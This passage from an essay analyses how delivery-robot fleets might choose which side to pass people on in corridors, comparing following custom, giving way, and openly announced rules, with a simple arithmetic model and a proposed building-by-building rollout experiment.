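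Two fleets in the same building could also follow different conventions. If one company's robots keep right and another's keep left, Ana has to recognise the brand to know which side to take. Thorough testing by both companies could miss this problem if each tested its robots in a building without the other's.

### Following, giving way or announcing a rule

The simplest policy for a robot fleet is to adopt the local convention. People don't have to change their behaviour, and the robots are usually where people expect them. But a large fleet that follows the majority also strengthens it. Suppose people are split 52 to 48 in favour of the right, and robots make up 20 per cent of the traffic. If every robot goes right, 62 per cent of all traffic does, and a custom may form where there was hardly one. If a later count put the right at 49 per cent, the whole fleet would switch to the left.

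An operator can reduce this effect by counting only passes between people and switching the robots' side only after a clear majority has lasted for weeks. The operator cannot remove the effect entirely, because people who have met the robots may pass each other differently. Robots that each learned from their own encounters would change less abruptly than robots that pooled their counts, but some would be on the wrong side during the change.

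A fleet can instead give way to each person, taking whichever side the person leaves free. In a building where 70 per cent of people keep right, a robot that always keeps right matches 70 per cent of them, while one that gives way can match nearly everyone who chooses early enough. In the Michigan hallway, the two controllers that people rated most competent both let the person influence the passing side. Giving way also leaves the custom to people, since the robot has no fixed side. It works less well at blind corners, in crowds where people want different things, and between two robots that each wait for the other to choose.

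The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces*, an opinion article, describes giving way to people as the current default for robots in public areas, except when they cross roads as pedestrians. It calls this default inadequate because a robot guiding a blind person, an automated wheelchair or a robot carrying emergency medicine may have a good claim to go first. The article suggests that such robots could show special colours or make quiet sounds, and that robots could send each other their priority levels. It also raises the question of what would stop a company from exaggerating the priority of its deliveries.

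These objections are much stronger when the question is who goes first than when it is which side to take. An automated wheelchair loses time if it must always wait, but it loses almost nothing by passing Ana on the left instead of the right. A company can gain by falsely claiming priority, whereas a robot that misreports its side only blocks its own way. Robots could therefore safely announce their side to each other even where nobody trusts their reports about their cargo.

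The third policy is to set a new rule openly, for example by posting signs that robots always keep left. Ana can then predict which side a robot will take before she sees it move. In the building where 70 per cent of people keep right, suppose a share *k* of people know the rule and follow it when they meet a robot, while the rest behave as before. A left-keeping robot matches a share *k* + 0.3(1 − *k*) of the people it meets. This is more than the 70 per cent it would match by following the custom only if *k* is above 57 per cent. That is hard to reach in a public building, because children, visitors and people who cannot read the sign may not know the rule.

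If the sign says that robots keep right, the share is *k* + 0.7(1 − *k*), which is never below 70 per cent. Announcing the side that people already use therefore causes no extra missed matches, however few people read the sign. An operator needs another reason to choose the opposite side, such as a drop along one wall or doors that open into the corridor. The people who use the space should have a say in that choice, because they will do most of the relearning. The World Economic Forum's article likewise calls for communities to have meaningful input into how robots operate.

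The policies can work together. A sensible default would be for robots to start on the usual side, announce it, and give way when somebody clearly goes the other way. Where no side is usual, a rule set openly seems better than one the first large fleet creates by accident.

Operators should also treat any update that changes the passing side as a change to a public rule, even if the change is a side effect. Software companies often release an update to a few machines at a time, which limits the harm from faults. If they released a new passing rule this way, robots of the same model would pass on different sides in one corridor, and Ana could not tell which had the new version. It would be better to update one whole building at a time, with notice.

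Updating the robots one building at a time would also allow an experiment that the word games cannot provide. An operator with a good reason to change the side its robots pass on could choose at random which buildings to update first, then count how often people pass each other on each side there and in the buildings not yet updated. If people moved towards the robots' new side when passing each other, and did so only in the updated buildings, the fleet would have shifted a human custom. If they changed sides only when passing robots, they would have learned one rule for robots and kept another for people.
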